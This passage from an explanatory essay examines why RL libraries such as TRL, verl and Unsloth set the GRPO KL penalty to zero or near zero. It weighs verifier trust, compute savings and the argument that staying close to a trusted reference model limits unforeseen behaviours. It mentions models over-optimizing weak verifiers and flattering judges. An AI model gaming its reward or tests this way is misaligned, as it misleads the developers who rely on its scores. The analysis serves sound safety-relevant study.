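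The studies behind this explanation support it only in part. Open-Reasoner-Zero, cited for the claim that the penalty isn't essential, compared runs with and without it, but used PPO rather than GRPO. DAPO and Liu and colleagues' paper, cited as examples of common practice, don't isolate the penalty's effect. All three used verifiers, but TRL's trainer also accepts learned reward models, and β is zero for both unless the user changes it. Someone who trains against a learned reward model with the default settings therefore gets no penalty, even though researchers introduced it for that situation.

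The same documentation still describes the aim of GRPO as raising the advantage while keeping the model close to the reference policy. With the default settings, nothing in the loss keeps the model close, because β is zero, which removes the KL penalty, and clipping has no effect with only one update per batch. Only the learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a cap on the size of each gradient limit how far the model moves in each update.

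Defaults vary among other libraries. verl's *Config Explanation*, last updated in October 2026, has the KL loss off by default, with a comment that it should be on for GRPO, and verl's GRPO guide gives the same instruction. EasyDeL's source code sets the KL coefficient to 0.04, the DeepSeekMath value. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* follows TRL. Tinker, a managed training service, supplies only low-level building blocks for reinforcement learning, so whoever writes the training loop decides whether to include a KL term.

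| Library | Setting for GRPO | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| TRL, from Hugging Face | 0 | Penalty not essential; common practice; less memory and faster training |
| Unsloth | 0 | Less memory and faster training |
| verl | Off unless the user switches it on, then 0.001 | None |
| EasyDeL | 0.04 | None |
| open-instruct, according to Lambert | 0.05 | None |

These values are poor evidence of what the developers believe, because people who know the code change the setting to suit the run. *GRPO implementation update* (vwxyzjn, 2025) records that the open-instruct developers were already trying β at 0.03, 0.01 and 0 in January 2025. Training scores were rising while results on MATH seemed to suffer, and the next thing to try was a fix to the KL term. The OLMo run that Lambert uses to illustrate healthy training also came from open-instruct and had β = 0, although the library now uses 0.05.

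### Why defaults spread without new tests

Hugging Face's release post, *TRL v1.0* (2026), reports 3 million downloads a month for the library, against about 100,000 for verl. Downloads are a crude measure, because automated systems account for many of them and TRL supports much besides GRPO. But the popular tools Unsloth and Axolotl are built on TRL, and the post lists "a shifted default" among the changes that immediately reached their users.

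The reasons for dropping the KL penalty can get lost when software libraries adopt the practice. TRL's documentation refers to studies, whereas Unsloth mentions only memory and speed. For a time, Unsloth's code for DAPO set β, the penalty's coefficient, to zero regardless of the value the user entered. Since November 2025, it has accepted the user's value and issued a warning.

Copying can also keep a penalty in place. A different page of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives an example configuration for R1-style training, taken from an open reproduction, with β = 0.001. Two users of the library can thus end up with different penalties because they started from different pages. The *Euston* project may also have copied its β of 0.001, which is the value a verl user gets by following the library's guide. The paper doesn't explain the choice, though it stresses that a model can't earn the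 reward by flattering a judge, and such trust in the verifier would suggest β = 0.

Testing a default properly takes at least two full training runs, more to rule out chance, and then tests of abilities that the training didn't target. Practitioners can see the drop in memory use on the first day, while any harm from leaving out the penalty may appear only after hundreds of steps or on a benchmark that nobody ran. In its TRL v1.0 post, Hugging Face says that training is "still too often driven by vibes." The reward curve rises, a few samples look better, and people convince themselves that the run is working.

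Dropping the penalty also removes a measurement. Lambert notes that practitioners watch the KL curve because a very large divergence usually means a bug or a broken model. TRL records the divergence only when β is above zero, so a run with the default β of zero has no KL curve. A team could measure the divergence with little compute, using a few hundred saved responses at each checkpoint, but it would have to think of doing so. TRL's maintainers plan to add automatic signals for policies that are "over-optimizing the verifier" or drifting away from familiar text, so they evidently don't regard verifiers as safe from exploitation.

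### Lambert's position and the move to the sampler

Lambert has given the clearest statement of the view behind β = 0. In the lecture on regularization, he writes that verifiable rewards are "much less prone to overoptimization than reward models", and that the KL penalty is therefore playing a smaller role. The comparison is fair for answers that a program can check exactly. It is still compatible with overoptimization where tests are weak, and his own co-authors found weak tests in their terminal tasks.

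The reasons Lambert gives for dropping the penalty in particular recipes are about performance. Early reasoning models were trained without it "to enhance learning". The GLM-5 team removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", a phrase he quotes from its report. In his own terminal project, it was dropped because reward was higher without it. He also notes that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy, but he gives no reason.

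Reliable verifiers removed the main reason for keeping the penalty, while higher scores and lower compute use gave teams reasons to drop it. A team that fully trusted its verifier but saw no gain from β = 0 could have kept the penalty. So in many cases, trust in verifiers probably made the change acceptable but didn't prompt it.

Saving compute has become a stronger motive for dropping the penalty as runs have grown. In the December lecture, Lambert estimates that Beam, a large model released in October 2026, took about 7.1 million GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, compared with 0.14 million for DeepSeek-R1. If a reference model added 2 per cent to a run of Beam's size, it would use about as many GPU-hours as all of R1's reinforcement learning, though on newer chips. He describes reinforcement learning at the frontier as mostly a problem of engineering, stability and throughput, and says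 that the learning signal comes mainly from work on the data. On that view, people deal with a faulty reward when they build the tasks, before optimization starts.

Practitioners still build safeguards into these recipes. In the first lecture, Lambert says regularization is "coming back into vogue" with large-scale tool use, now to limit drift from the sampler. TRL's defaults show the same shift. When TRL generates text with vLLM, it corrects for the mismatch with the trainer by default, and it discards a whole response if its probability under the trainer is more than three times its probability under the sampler.

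DeepSeek-V3.2 has a related rule that itself uses a KL divergence. For each response with a negative advantage, the trainer averages this quantity over the tokens:

log( π_sampler / π )

If the average per-token fall in a wrong answer's log-probability since sampling is above a threshold, the answer has no effect on the reward part of the update. DeepSeek says that a model learns most from its own mistakes, and that mistakes it would no longer make can mislead it. If the threshold were 0.05 nats, a 2,000-token wrong answer whose total log-probability had fallen by 60 nats would still be included, because the average fall is 0.03 nats per token. An answer of the same length that had fallen by 200 nats, or 0.1 per token, would be excluded.

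A team can remove the KL penalty in some domains and still use KL to measure distance, which suggests that the team doesn't distrust KL in general. But the rule that uses this measure guards against stale or mismatched data, not a faulty reward, so it isn't evidence of conservative optimization in the older sense.

DeepSeek also protected earlier abilities by merging reasoning, agent and alignment training into one stage, because training in separate stages tends to make a model forget what it learned before. The combined training preserves some of the abilities that a penalty might otherwise protect, but only those the team included.

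### The case for staying close to a trusted model

Gallouédec mentioned safety in a list but didn't develop the point. The strongest version, from researchers such as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, is that a limit on distance from a trusted model covers even failures that nobody foresaw, unlike a verifier, monitor or benchmark. A behaviour the trusted model would almost never show can't become common without a large divergence. If the policy may move only 0.1 nats from the reference over a whole response, anything the reference does once in a million responses can rise to at most about 1.2 per cent of responses. This holds for every such behaviour, including those for which no test exists.

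The usual reply is that the KL penalty in reasoning recipes was always too weak to stop a rare behaviour from taking over. At β = 0.001, a one-point gain in reward offsets a divergence of up to 1,000 nats, and making a one-in-a-million behaviour certain takes only about 14.

The reply is right about the values in use, so lowering the KL coefficient from 0.001 to zero is only weak evidence that a team trusts its verifier. The change removes so little protection that it requires very little trust, though training may become somewhat less stable.

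A KL penalty that was too weak to protect anyone is no evidence about a strong one, so it doesn't weaken the argument for keeping a model close to its reference model. The main objection to a strong penalty is that it suppresses rare honest solutions as much as rare cheats, and developers of reasoning models want the honest solutions. Among the published recipes, Tulu 3, whose developers had a general model to protect, comes closest to an exception.
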